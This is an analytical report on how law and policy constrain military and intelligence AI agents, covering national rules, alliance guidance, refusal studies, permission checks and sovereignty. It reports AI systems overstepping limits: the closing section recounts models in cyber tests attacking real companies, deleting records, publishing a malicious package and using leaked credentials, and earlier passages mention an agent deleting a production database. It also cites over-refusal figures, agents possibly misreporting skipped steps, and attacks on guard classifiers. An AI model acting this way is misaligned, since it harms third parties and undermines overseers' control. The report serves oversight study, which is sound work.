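Canada's public documents set out more goals than rules. The defence department's 2024 strategy aims for armed forces that are "AI-enabled" by 2030 and lists ethics and trust among its lines of effort, but it doesn't prescribe approvals or logs for particular systems. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence agency, has promised in its own strategy to expand its use of AI step by step, with rigorous testing and trained people in the loop. The government's better-known directive on automated decisions is more precise, but it covers administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a permit.

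The firmer limits come from the CSE's statute. An independent Intelligence Commissioner must approve the minister's authorisations for foreign intelligence and cybersecurity work before they take effect. The defence minister can authorise cyber operations against foreign targets without that approval, but must first consult the foreign minister or, for active operations, have the foreign minister's consent or request. An AI system that sorts intercepts therefore works under an authorisation the commissioner has approved, while an AI agent that attacks a foreign server needs only ministerial authorisation. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can examine both kinds of work afterwards, but its recommendations aren't binding.

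Australia's policy on government use of AI excludes the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community, which may adopt parts of it voluntarily. The defence department's scientists published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* in 2021, with checklists and a risk matrix organised around responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. It is detailed enough for a project team to use, but it is a technical report, not official policy. The Australian Signals Directorate, which gathers signals intelligence and conducts offensive cyber operations, answers to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who can compel evidence and check whether its activities are lawful and proper. As in New Zealand, the inspector's powers apply to the agency's conduct, so they cover its use of AI even though they don't mention AI specifically.

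### NATO principles and Five Eyes advice

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use with its first AI strategy in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Lawfulness requires AI to comply with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law "as applicable" (Paganini, 2021, *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence*). Governability, which matters most for an agent, requires appropriate interaction between people and machines and the ability to switch a system off when it behaves in unintended ways.

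NATO's AI principles cover defence in general and don't address cyber operations or intelligence separately. They are political commitments, so members face no legal penalty for ignoring them. A Data and AI Review Board is supposed to turn them into practical guidance, and JSP 936 mentions its work on a certification standard. Accountability in human-machine teams was still unsettled in 2024, when NATO's revised strategy listed it among the issues that merited attention. The alliance's digital strategy of January 2026 recommits members to responsible use and urges them to adopt technology faster, with both in the same list of priorities (NATO, 2026).

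The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have produced more practical advice. In April 2024 the NSA and its partners published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* for organisations that install models built by others. It recommends running the model in a hardened, separate environment, protecting its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), testing it again after changes, and logging its inputs and outputs. The NSA wrote it with national security systems in mind, so it is directly relevant to a commercial model on a secret network.

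Guidance on AI agents followed on 1 May 2026, from agencies that include the NSA and the cyber authorities of all the Five Eyes countries. It is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the agencies recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

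If that summary is accurate, the advice is in tension with what some of the same governments are doing. US Army Cyber Command already runs agents on part of its live network, where finding an intruder is a sensitive task. The command could reply that its agents have narrow permissions and human supervision, and that the guide addresses organisations with fewer specialists. Even if that reply were unconvincing, the command could keep using the agents, because the guide is advice and nobody enforces it.

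### The European Union's exclusion

The EU's AI Act, the most prominent binding law on AI, doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who runs it, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. EU members insisted on the exclusion because the EU's treaties leave national security to them.

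Because of the word "exclusively", the Act applies when an intelligence agency lends its analysis tool to the police for ordinary criminal cases. A company that sells a general-purpose model to European civilians must also follow the Act's rules for such models, even if it also supplies armies. The Act covers police and border agencies too, but gives them their own exceptions, which the campaign group Statewatch's *Automating authority* treats as loopholes.

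Older law fills part of the gap. National statutes govern each country's intelligence agencies, and the law of armed conflict applies to cyber attacks in war. The European Convention on Human Rights binds Britain and every EU member. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that bulk interception needs "end-to-end safeguards", including independent authorisation at the start and review afterwards. An agency that uses AI to search intercepted messages must meet those requirements even if the AI Act exempts it. But the judgment doesn't specify how to test a model or when a person must check the output. The Council of Europe's newer AI treaty doesn't help much either, because it excludes national defence and lets countries exempt activities that protect national security.

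### What is known of Israel and China

The Israeli military has not published its rules for AI in intelligence, but it has described them in replies to journalists. After reports in 2024 about Lavender, a system said to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, the military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It said that its information systems were tools for analysts, and that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful.

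Outside accounts differ sharply. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds reviewing a target that an algorithm had identified, according to War on the Rocks. Human rights investigators accuse Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths, partly through its use of Lavender, which Israel denies. A directive to examine a target independently may set no minimum time, so both accounts of the review could be true on paper, but a 20-second check would be a formality.

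China's official texts are mostly written for diplomats. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, China called on countries to keep weapons under human control and ensure that people could suspend them at any time. A second paper, in 2022, described the autonomous weapons that China considers unacceptable. One of their features is that nobody can stop them once they have started, so the description apparently excludes a weapon with a working off switch. Neither paper covers AI agents that gather intelligence or break into networks.

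China regulates generative AI that companies offer to the public, but its Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Any detailed rules for military AI probably come from there. Foreign analysts study procurement notices and articles in Chinese military journals, which show strong interest in using language models for intelligence. They can use these sources to infer what the military wants to buy, but not what a commander may let an agent do.

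### The rules compared

| Rules | Reach | Who answers | Human control | Records | Checks and force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | UK defence ministry | Senior officer in each organisation | "Meaningful", depending on context | AI labels, data sources, risk decisions | Internal; binds staff, who can tailor it |
| Intelligence law in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | What agencies may collect or do | Ministers and agency heads | No general rule for AI | Warrants and authorisations | Independent overseers; statute |
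| NATO principles | Defence in general | A human, not further specified | Ability to switch off | "Traceability", with no set format | Member states; political commitment |
| Five Eyes guidance | Any organisation | Whoever deploys the system | Narrow access, low-risk tasks | Inputs and outputs | No enforcement; advice |
| EU AI Act | Excludes military and national security uses | Left to national law | Left to national law | Left to national law | National courts and overseers |
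| Israeli directives | Targeting, by official description | Not published | Analyst examines each target | Not published | Not published |
| Chinese position papers | Weapons | The state | Ability to suspend | None specified | No enforcement; diplomatic statement |

The texts are most alike in their wording on human control. Even the Chinese papers and the NATO principles both call for people to be able to stop a machine. The statutes have the most force, but they regulate the intrusion or the operation and leave the AI's design to the agency. JSP 936 regulates the AI itself, but the ministry that wrote it also grants the approvals and judges the results. None of the public texts specifies which actions an agent may take on a network before a person approves. Two NATO members could therefore run agents on a shared network, one that needs approval to disconnect a computer and one that doesn't,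 and both members could truthfully claim to follow the same principles.

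## How orders and legal limits are written into an AI system

No public text specifies which actions an agent may take on a network before a person approves, so each command has to decide for itself. At US Army Cyber Command, staff watch an agent perform a routine task, and a governance board then decides whether the agent may do it unsupervised, according to Ceder's *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026).

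The board's decision takes effect only when someone writes it into the system. A developer can train the model to follow the rule or give it the rule as an instruction, or an engineer can put separate software between the model and the network to enforce it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls merely telling a model the rule "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Giving the agent an account without permission to delete would have prevented this.

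### Training, and what models refuse

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights until the answers they want become more likely. This is the main way to make a model steerable, in the sense of NSPM-11. The vendor trains a closed commercial model, while a government can further train a model whose weights it holds. Training usually takes weeks or longer, so it suits lasting behaviour, not orders that change overnight. Nobody can read the rule in the weights. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Cyber Command is building infrastructure that lets its operators swap one vendor's model for another. A rule trained into only one model is lost in the swap.

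Training can also make a model refuse lawful requests. Several research teams have measured how often commercial models refuse lawful military or cyber defence requests, and their results differ widely.

The highest figures come from *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026). US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that they expected a model might consider unsafe, and the researchers tested 31 public models on them. DeepSeek R1 answered 67% of the questions and GPT 5 Nano only 1.5%. Outright refusals made up 45% of the responses from Claude 4.5 Opus, 55% from Gemini 3 Flash and 95% from GPT 5.2. The veterans chose questions that were likely to cause problems, so these figures don't measure refusal rates for ordinary military work. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models and so benefits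 if civilian ones look unsuitable. But one of the company's own models, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tuned for military use, refused 97% of the questions, the same as the original.

The best evidence on cyber defence comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which uses 2,390 requests from a US competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused, deflected or gave only generic help in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 43.8% for hardening a system against attack and 34.3% for analysing malicious software, but zero for reading logs. It was higher for requests that mentioned the user's authorisation (21.8%) than for those that didn't (11.6%), perhaps because people trying to trick a model often make the same claim. This is awkward for a military agent, whose standing instructions would naturally mention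 that it is authorised. A person who gets a refusal can ask a colleague or do the job by hand, but an agent might skip the step and still report the task as complete.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found few refusals when it tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where and how a force may act against an adversary. The low number of refusals is probably due to the test. The team had screened out violent content, and the questions asked what a rule requires, not for help with an operation. A model could correctly state the rule on detainees and still refuse to help plan a raid.

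The results suggest that models rarely refuse to explain military rules but often refuse requests that resemble an attack. All the models tested are now at least a generation old, and the versions on classified networks may behave differently.

A refusal isn't always a fault. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard ask whether an intelligent machine should refuse an order that breaches humanitarian law or the rules of engagement. Today's trained refusals are a poor way to screen out such orders, because they seem to depend on how closely a request resembles a harmful one rather than on whether the person making it has the authority to do so.

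### Instructions and classifiers

Standing instructions are popular because whoever runs the harness can rewrite them in minutes in plain English, but they don't guarantee that the agent will comply. Baracaldo notes that even a harmless error, such as a missing file, can lead an agent to start unauthorised reconnaissance. Hostile text can also override the instructions, which is especially dangerous for an agent that reads material intruders leave behind. Instructions are still worth writing because they help the model plan, so fewer of its requests are blocked later.

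The operator of a classifier, whether vendor or government, can change a threshold or a list of banned words in minutes, though retraining takes longer. Some filters apply an exact rule, such as stopping every document marked "TOP SECRET" from leaving an enclave, but that filter will miss a secret that somebody forgot to mark. Most classifiers are trained models that estimate a probability. For a vague rule, such as not revealing how an agency obtained its information, an estimate may be the best that software can do.

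These estimates produce both false alarms and misses. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank response to 13% of the veterans' questions, which FitzGerald and colleagues attribute to a filter separate from the model. Other researchers used an attack called FragFuse to get past three published guard systems that rely on language models. Baracaldo advises against using a model to guard itself, because a trick that works on the model will probably also work on it as the guard.

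### Permissions and policy outside the model

Tool permissions are firmer. A network administrator can change them in minutes, and the change applies to the agent's next action. But they are less specific than military orders, because an account that is allowed to isolate computers can usually isolate any computer within its reach, at any hour and for any reason.

A policy check outside the model can be as specific as the order it enforces. Baracaldo recommends a design that computer security has used for years, in which an enforcement point intercepts each action, a decision point compares it with the rules, and a separate store holds the rules. Staff can then change a rule without changing the model or the harness. In a military unit, the commander's staff would presumably control the store, and a new order could take effect as soon as the right officer signed it.

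*NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns a written policy into a check of this kind. It takes its facts only from users and tool results, never from the model's own statements, and each check takes microseconds. The researchers rebuilt a rival design in which a language model reads the whole conversation before every change, which made their airline simulations take 74% longer on average. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern a model while it runs, likewise concludes that controls outside the model may hold up better than those inside it.

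An outside check can still fail. If a tool can reach the network without passing through the enforcement point, the rules don't constrain it. The rules may also be wrong or incomplete, and the software will still apply them as written. *ToolGuardian* (2026) makes this point about its own rules and recommends checking how many of them the test cases exercise and having people who didn't write the rules write some of the scenarios.

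### A request to isolate a computer

Suppose the agent checking the suspicious Army computer finds files going to a hostile server, and the model outputs a request to isolate the machine. The military's checks aren't public, so the example below is invented, but its logic follows the civilian designs.

```
function check(request, now):

    order = order_store.find(request.mission)
    if order is missing, unsigned or revoked:     return REFUSE
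    if request.action not in order.actions:       return REFUSE

    facts = network_records.find(request.computer)
    if any field needed below is blank:           return REFER(duty_officer)

    if request.computer not in order.assets:      return REFUSE
    if now is outside order.time_window:          return REFUSE
    if another order in force forbids the action: return REFER(commander_over_both)

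    approver = order.approver
    if facts.services_lost overlaps order.protected_services:
        approver = order.senior_approver

    if approver is NOT_REQUIRED:                  return ALLOW
    if approver has signed this exact request:    return ALLOW
    return REFER(approver)
```

The harness supplies the mission number, because a model that could set its own could select the mission with the loosest rules. For the same reason, the check uses network records to determine the effect on protected services and ignores any claim in the model's output that nobody uses the computer.

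| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Listed laptop, within the time window, approver has signed | Allow |
| Laptop that isn't on the asset list | Refuse |
| Listed laptop, an hour after the order expires | Refuse |
| Listed server that runs the base clinic's patient records | Refer to the senior approver |
| Listed laptop, but the order's approver field is blank | Refer to the duty officer |
| Listed laptop in a building that a second order says must stay connected | Refer to the commander over both |

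In the last two cases, the duty officer has to fill in the blank field or the commander has to amend one of the orders, rather than simply clicking "approve". The agent then submits its request again. This takes longer, but it also corrects the order for later requests.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) combines the two methods. The software firmly blocks the tool until a language model judges that the policy's conditions for a change have been met. Lifting the block therefore still depends on a model's judgement, whereas every test in the example above is a comparison that a clerk could do by hand.

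The check depends on accurate records. If the clinic moved its appointment system onto an ordinary-looking laptop and nobody updated the inventory, the check will classify the laptop as unimportant.

### Blank fields and conflicting orders

A blank approver field is the most dangerous case, because many programs treat a blank as "none". If the programmer is careless, a clerical omission could let the system act without approval. The example avoids this by requiring an officer to enter an explicit value, NOT_REQUIRED, when no approver is needed.

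*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem with writing missions for military robots in OWL, a logical language. OWL treats an unrecorded fact as unknown, not as false. If every strike must have an approver and none is listed for a particular strike, software using OWL can infer that an approver exists somewhere, when the commander needs an alarm. The team began looking at a different tool to avoid this.

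The default is what the check does when it can't reach an answer. If the default is to allow the request, the system gains authority wherever an order has a gap. If it is to refuse, an intruder may go on copying files while staff look for the missing entry. Referring the request to a person seems best, but only if somebody responds in time, so the system needs a second default for when nobody does.

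A sensible second default depends on whether people can undo the action. Reconnecting a laptop is easy, so a commander might let the agent isolate one for ten minutes while the duty officer is on the way. Destroying data on a foreign server that has no backup is permanent, so the agent should refuse by default. Hospitals write some exceptions into their rules for similar reasons, such as a "break-the-glass" rule that lets an emergency doctor open the chart of a patient who is normally in another doctor's care.

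An AI agent that loses contact with its commander needs its default rules on board. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which a planner writes an ordinary operation order and pairs its paragraphs with rules that software can apply. The system has not been fielded. In their fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone in the mountains carries a chip that tests every manoeuvre against the rules, with or without a radio link. The drone loses its authority to act when it reaches limits set in the plan. ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned self-copying agent, would need a similar check, but it would run on an adversary's computers, which would have no trusted chip to protect that check.

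Conflicts between orders are harder to settle than gaps. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out that legal norms often contradict or override one another. Under long-standing legal principles, a higher authority prevails over a lower one, a later rule over an earlier one, and a specific rule over a general one. Formats such as LegalRuleML let a drafter mark one rule as giving way to another.

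But the principles can conflict with each other. Suppose a senior headquarters ordered last month that agents may isolate any listed computer, and a local commander ordered yesterday that one building must stay connected during an exercise. An agent that follows the higher-ranking order may isolate a listed laptop in that building, but one that follows the newer or more detailed order must leave it connected. A programmer can encode any of these priorities, but somebody with authority over both commanders has to choose one. Brutzman's team assumed that the mission plan had already settled such matters.

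Much commercial software handles the problem worse. According to Baracaldo, most current frameworks pick the relevant rule by how closely its wording resembles the request. Such software would treat "isolate all listed machines" and "do not isolate listed machines" as almost identical.

Allies who share a network face the same difficulty when their approval rules differ. Blycha and colleagues propose that the two governments record their restrictions in a shared agreement and that both countries' systems apply the same version. The allies would then at least discover their disagreement before an operation.

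### Which rules can be coded

Lists, locations, times and ranks are easy to code. In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tobias Vestner argues that rules of engagement are a good basis for governing military AI. They can limit a system to a zone or a list of tasks, set time checks, and specify when an operator must refer a decision upwards. An accompanying letter usually sets out which level of command may change which limits. Nearly all of this could go straight into a check like the one above, although drawing a zone on a computer network is harder than drawing one on a map.

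Other rules depend on words with no fixed definition. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, contrasts concrete rules, which anyone who understands them can apply, with abstract ones. For example, a treaty on the law of armed conflict requires "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians in operations at sea or in the air, but communities differ on what "reasonable" means. Soldiers can follow such a rule because they understand its terms without having to define them, whereas a programmer has to define them first.

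*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Harm and advantage have no common unit, and the advantage depends on what the commander is trying to achieve. The list of protected services in the example is a crude substitute for this judgement. Whoever wrote the list decided in advance that the clinic matters more than, say, the payroll office, and the software applies that ranking even on payday, when an attack on the payroll office would do more harm than usual.

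*Necessity* depends on the alternatives. Blocking one internet address might stop the leak just as effectively as isolating the computer. A check can require the agent to submit a list of alternatives, but it can't verify that the list is complete.

*Good faith* is about a person's state of mind, so the check can confirm that an officer signed the request, but not that the officer had read it or honestly believed the reasons given.

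A language model's assessment of whether an action complies with these abstract rules may be useful as a warning to a human, but it would be a weak basis for allowing the action. Johns and colleagues found that the best models answered about 95% of their questions correctly, so models have learned the texts fairly well. The models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees, where the rules call for more judgement. Choosing the right answer from a list is also much easier than recognising during an operation that a rule applies.

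The robot missions that Brutzman and colleagues designed have a similar gap. Each step leads to another through one of three branches: success, final failure, or a constraint, meaning that carrying on would break a limit. A constraint can send the decision to a human commander, for example before the robot uses lethal force. Software can then prove that no path through the plan breaks a constraint. The proof is valuable, but it assumes that the robot will recognise an imminent breach, and developers and commanders still have to define what a breach looks like.

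Language models can also help write the rules. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), which turns traffic law into code, reports that models often produce incomplete logic unless a person first simplifies the text. In *ActGov* (2026), a model only proposes policies, while fixed rules determine which actions go ahead.

Brian Hermann, who runs cyber programmes at the Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency, expects people to approve AI-written rules for responding to attacks at first, and later to let some take effect immediately. MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine* reports that he also worries about an adversary poisoning the AI. A check outside the model offers much less protection if a compromised model can write the rules.

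### Whether to fix the law in advance

Many military writers want legal limits built into AI systems. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that limits work better when they are part of a system's objectives, interfaces and escalation thresholds than when they depend on occasional outside reviews. The essay doesn't test this claim, but its point about speed is convincing, because a legal review every six months can't stop an agent that acts in seconds.

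Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design II* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes monitors that keep a combat aircraft's autonomous software within tested limits and can hand control back to a person. Mako thinks such features make legal compliance more feasible. They don't stop an operator from trusting the machine too much, though, and frequent software updates make it hard to keep the records current.

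The main objection to writing legal limits into code is that it fixes one reading of a law that people still dispute. For instance, states disagree about whether deleting civilian data counts as an "attack" under the law of armed conflict. A lawyer advising on one operation can give a cautious answer and change it for the next, but a programmer has to pick an answer before the first mission, and few people outside the project may know that anyone made a choice. Every agent that uses the code will then apply that answer, perhaps long after the lawyers have changed their minds.

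In the Lieber Institute's *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022), the law professor Ashley Deeks sees some advantage in making legal choices early. Writing the code may force officials to agree on which law applies, and doing so before an operation gives people outside the Defense Department more chance to take part. It may also make past decisions easier to audit. Under Deeks's approach, lawyers would help choose the facts that matter and an algorithm would make a prediction, but military lawyers, not the software, would decide whether the target met the legal test.

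That division of labour seems right for cyber operations too. A commander can safely code the outer limits, such as the asset list and the expiry time, because they narrow what the agent may do without settling what the law means. A person should decide disputed questions of law. Any coded rule that depends on an interpretation of the law should be stored with the name of whoever adopted it and an expiry date, so that somebody has to review it.

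Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, told Axios in April 2026 that existing military rules are enough to govern the danger to civilian infrastructure, without new policies for AI. If the command trained a model to hack an entire country, Novotny said, "we know going in about hospitals, schools and so on". The command would then test whether the model followed its instructions. Novotny also ruled out ever releasing a tool without a human in the loop.

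Novotny is right that the legal duties don't change when a model does the work, and software is good at enforcing rules like a list of hospitals. But the existing rules were written for people. An operator who finds patient records in a network that isn't on the list will probably stop and ask, while an agent will do so only if somebody has written a rule for that case or its training happens to have made it equally cautious.

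## Legal authority, territory and the reach of an AI system

An order's list of permitted machines depends on earlier legal judgements. In the United States, a cyber operation has to stay within four boundaries: the authority the team is using, the people the operation affects, the country the computers are in, and who owns them. Crossing any one of them can make the operation illegal. For example, an Army analyst who may examine any Army laptop on a base needs different permission to examine a visitor's own laptop on the same desk.

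### Military, intelligence and police authority

Title 10 of the US Code governs the armed forces, and Title 50 covers most intelligence work. Under Section 394 of Title 10, as published by govinfo, the defense secretary must conduct military cyber operations "when appropriately authorized", including clandestine ones, to defend the country and its allies. Title 50 defines covert action as an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The president must approve such action in a written finding, and the intelligence committees in Congress oversee it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, the definition excludes intelligence collection, law enforcement and "traditional military activities". Section 394 classifies clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities,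 so Cyber Command can hide its role without a presidential finding.

The same cyber intrusion can fall under Title 10 or Title 50, depending on its purpose. Breaking into a foreign router is intelligence collection if the aim is to read the traffic, and a military operation if the aim is to prepare an attack. *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate* (Wall, 2011) argues that the two titles support each other and that an operation is military if the defense secretary ordered it and military officers control it. This test is fairly clear in principle, but *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (2024) points out that constant competition between states has blurred the line between peace and armed conflict, which makes the two kinds of work harder to separate in practice.

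An AI agent can't work out its authority from the tool it is using, because the same tool is often used under different authorities. The order has to state the authority, and the harness has to attach it to each request. The authority also determines who must be told about the operation afterwards. The defense secretary has to notify Congress of certain sensitive military cyber operations. The criteria in the statute include a medium or high chance of collateral effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection. An agent could help estimate these risks, but somebody in the department has to sign the estimate.

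The FBI can search a computer inside the United States with a judge's warrant. The armed forces mostly can't conduct such a search for the FBI, because the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use them to enforce domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. Cyber Command may defend the military's own networks, and it can pass on what it learns about a foreign hacker. But if its AI agent followed that hacker onto a private computer in Ohio and searched the disk for evidence, the command would be doing police work. National Guard members under a governor's command are outside the act, so they may face different limits from federal troops using the same agent.

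### The people whose data an agent reads

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people in the United States, and to some extent Americans abroad, from unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that it doesn't protect the foreign property of a foreigner with no substantial ties to the country. Surveillance law therefore depends heavily on who counts as a US person, a status that US organisations can also have.

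The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 generally requires a court order to intercept a particular person's communications inside the United States for intelligence purposes. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each target. This collection also includes any messages Americans send to those foreigners. AP's *Trump urges extending foreign surveillance program* (2026) explains that the CIA, NSA and FBI can all analyse the collection, and that critics want them to get a warrant before they look at an American's messages.

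Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the collection that FISA doesn't cover, including most interception of foreigners abroad. Agencies may keep and share information about US persons only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. A president can amend the order without Congress.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress hadn't renewed it. Collection continues because a special court approves it through yearly certifications, and the current one is valid until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) reports that the powers to target Americans abroad lapsed too, but the older parts of FISA, which use individual court orders, don't expire. In mid-November Congress had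 not decided whether to put a renewal into the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Unless Congress acts, an NSA collection system will be legally allowed to collect less from a date in March, even though no cable or server will have moved. The software's rules therefore need to include the date on which the legal limits change.

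The current debate over warrants barely addresses AI. A rule about searching Americans' data is easy to apply when an analyst searches for an American by name. But if the analyst asks a language model to summarise 10,000 intercepted messages, the summary may include what an American wrote even though nobody searched for that person. It is much less clear whether a warrant rule would cover this, so drafters would need to address it directly.

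### Why the network doesn't show the legal lines

Engineers divide networks by address, cable, password and security level, none of which corresponds to a legal category. An email between two foreigners may pass through a data centre in Virginia, and an American's email to a neighbour may sit on a disk in Ireland. The same message can also fall under different rules depending on where the agency copied it. Section 702 applies if an American company handed it over, and Executive Order 12333 applies if the NSA took it from a cable abroad. The agency can't tell from the message itself which applies, so each copy needs a label that records how the agency got it, and any summary an AI system makes should carry the labels of everything that went into it.

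Suppose an agent defending an Army network finds a malicious program on a laptop. The program contacts a server for instructions every few minutes. The server's address belongs to a hosting company in an allied country. A small clinic's website, where patients can see their records, uses the same address.

| Question | What the agent can find out from outside | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
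| Where is the server? | Country where the company registered the address; response times | Location of the real server, if this one only relays traffic |
| Who owns it? | The hosting company | Who rents it, and whether that name is genuine |
| Who else uses it? | Websites that share the address | Private databases with no public name |
| Who controls the intrusion? | Similarities to earlier attacks | Whether the person is a criminal, a foreign officer or a US person |

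A short response time is good evidence that a machine is not far away. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the question must have come from at most 1,000 kilometres away. But the machine that replied may be a relay for a controller on another continent.

Ownership is harder to determine. The hosting company owns the physical machine and rents out slices of it. The intruder may have rented one slice under a false name while the clinic uses another, in which case someone could remove the intruder's slice without touching the patients' records. Or the intruder may have broken into the clinic's own server, so that the malicious program and the records are on the same disk. These two situations can look identical from outside, so the agent could not tell whether it should enter the server without first entering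 it.

The AI system can still immediately block the server's address at the edge of the Army's network. This affects only Army computers, and a commander can authorise it in advance. The system should refer anything that touches the server itself to a person, who decides whether to act and under which authority. Police in the allied country could get the customer's details from the hosting company and have the company copy the right disk, an intelligence agency could quietly watch the server, or Cyber Command could disable it.

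At this point, the agent should prepare the decision by listing the server's known users and the evidence for each. If the owner is unknown, it should record that, because a confident guess about who rents the server could put the case through the wrong legal process.

### Whether entering a foreign server breaks international law

American law determines who in the US government may act, but not whether a cyber operation wrongs an allied country. States agree that sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory, matters in cyberspace, but they disagree about whether it is a binding rule in its own right, which a cyber operation can break, or a principle behind other rules.

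Britain takes the second view. In *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a 2022 speech as attorney general, Braverman said that any prohibition must be clearly established in international law and that sovereignty is too general a concept to supply one. Britain relies instead on the ban on intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another in matters that state is free to decide for itself. Covert operations that coercively prevent essential medical care would break that ban, and Braverman's examples include disabling hospital computers.

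Most other states that have taken a position treat sovereignty as a legal rule. Germany calls it a legal norm in its own right. Brazil argues that states already owe each other respect for sovereignty and that no settled practice has created an exception for cyber operations. CCDCOE's *Sovereignty*, a web page from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, collects these statements. The United States is closer to Britain's position. It has said since 2016 that remote operations on another state's territory aren't automatically unlawful, especially if their effects are minimal, but it leaves open that some could be.

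The states that accept a rule disagree about how much it forbids. Canada's 2022 statement, the most helpful for the clinic case, says that forcing someone to reboot a computer or reinstall its operating system probably doesn't violate sovereignty, but that putting patients at risk by blocking access to their records would. France is stricter, and holds that unauthorised entry into French systems may already be a breach. The African Union took a similar view in its 2024 common position. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) quotes the position, which treats any unauthorised access by a state as unlawful, with no minimum level of harm. The position also rules out law enforcement on foreign territory without permission, even if the police damage nothing.

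So the lawfulness of deleting the intruder's program depends on whose view of the law the commander applies.

| View | Delete the program, clinic unaffected | Delete the program, patient records go offline |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Probably lawful | Could be unlawful, if coercive |
| Canada | Probably lawful | Unlawful if it puts patients at risk |
| France | May be a breach | Breach |
| African Union | Unlawful | Unlawful |

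The split cuts across alliances. France is closer to China, which lists unauthorised penetration among possible violations, than to Britain. Still, NATO members agree on the extreme cases. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports on a study of their published positions. The study found that most would treat substantial harm on another state's territory as a breach and negligible effects as no breach. They judge the cases in between one by one. Of the 32 members, 27 have stated a position, ten of them only through a joint EU declaration.

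A programmer can't turn this into a single rule. The agent's software could store each country's published view and warn a commander that the server is probably in a country with a strict view. If the server is in an allied country, it is usually better to ask that country's government for consent. Consent removes the sovereignty objection, so the commander doesn't have to rely on a disputed point of law. But asking takes time, and the intruder may have moved to another server by then.

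### When AI models left their test environments

In 2026 several AI models entered real companies' systems during cyber tests. These incidents are the best public evidence of what an agent does when the boundary in its instructions doesn't match the network.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in September. In all four, a model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. According to Anthropic's September assessment, none of the instructions specified which systems were in scope or limited where the model could search.

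Each model treated ownership differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Its written reasoning identified the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, since the test network could reach it. The model downloaded user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public repository for the Python programming language. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's leaked credentials to get further in.
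- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application. It stopped after finding that the machine sat in a cloud account with no connection to the exercise.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in January, broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

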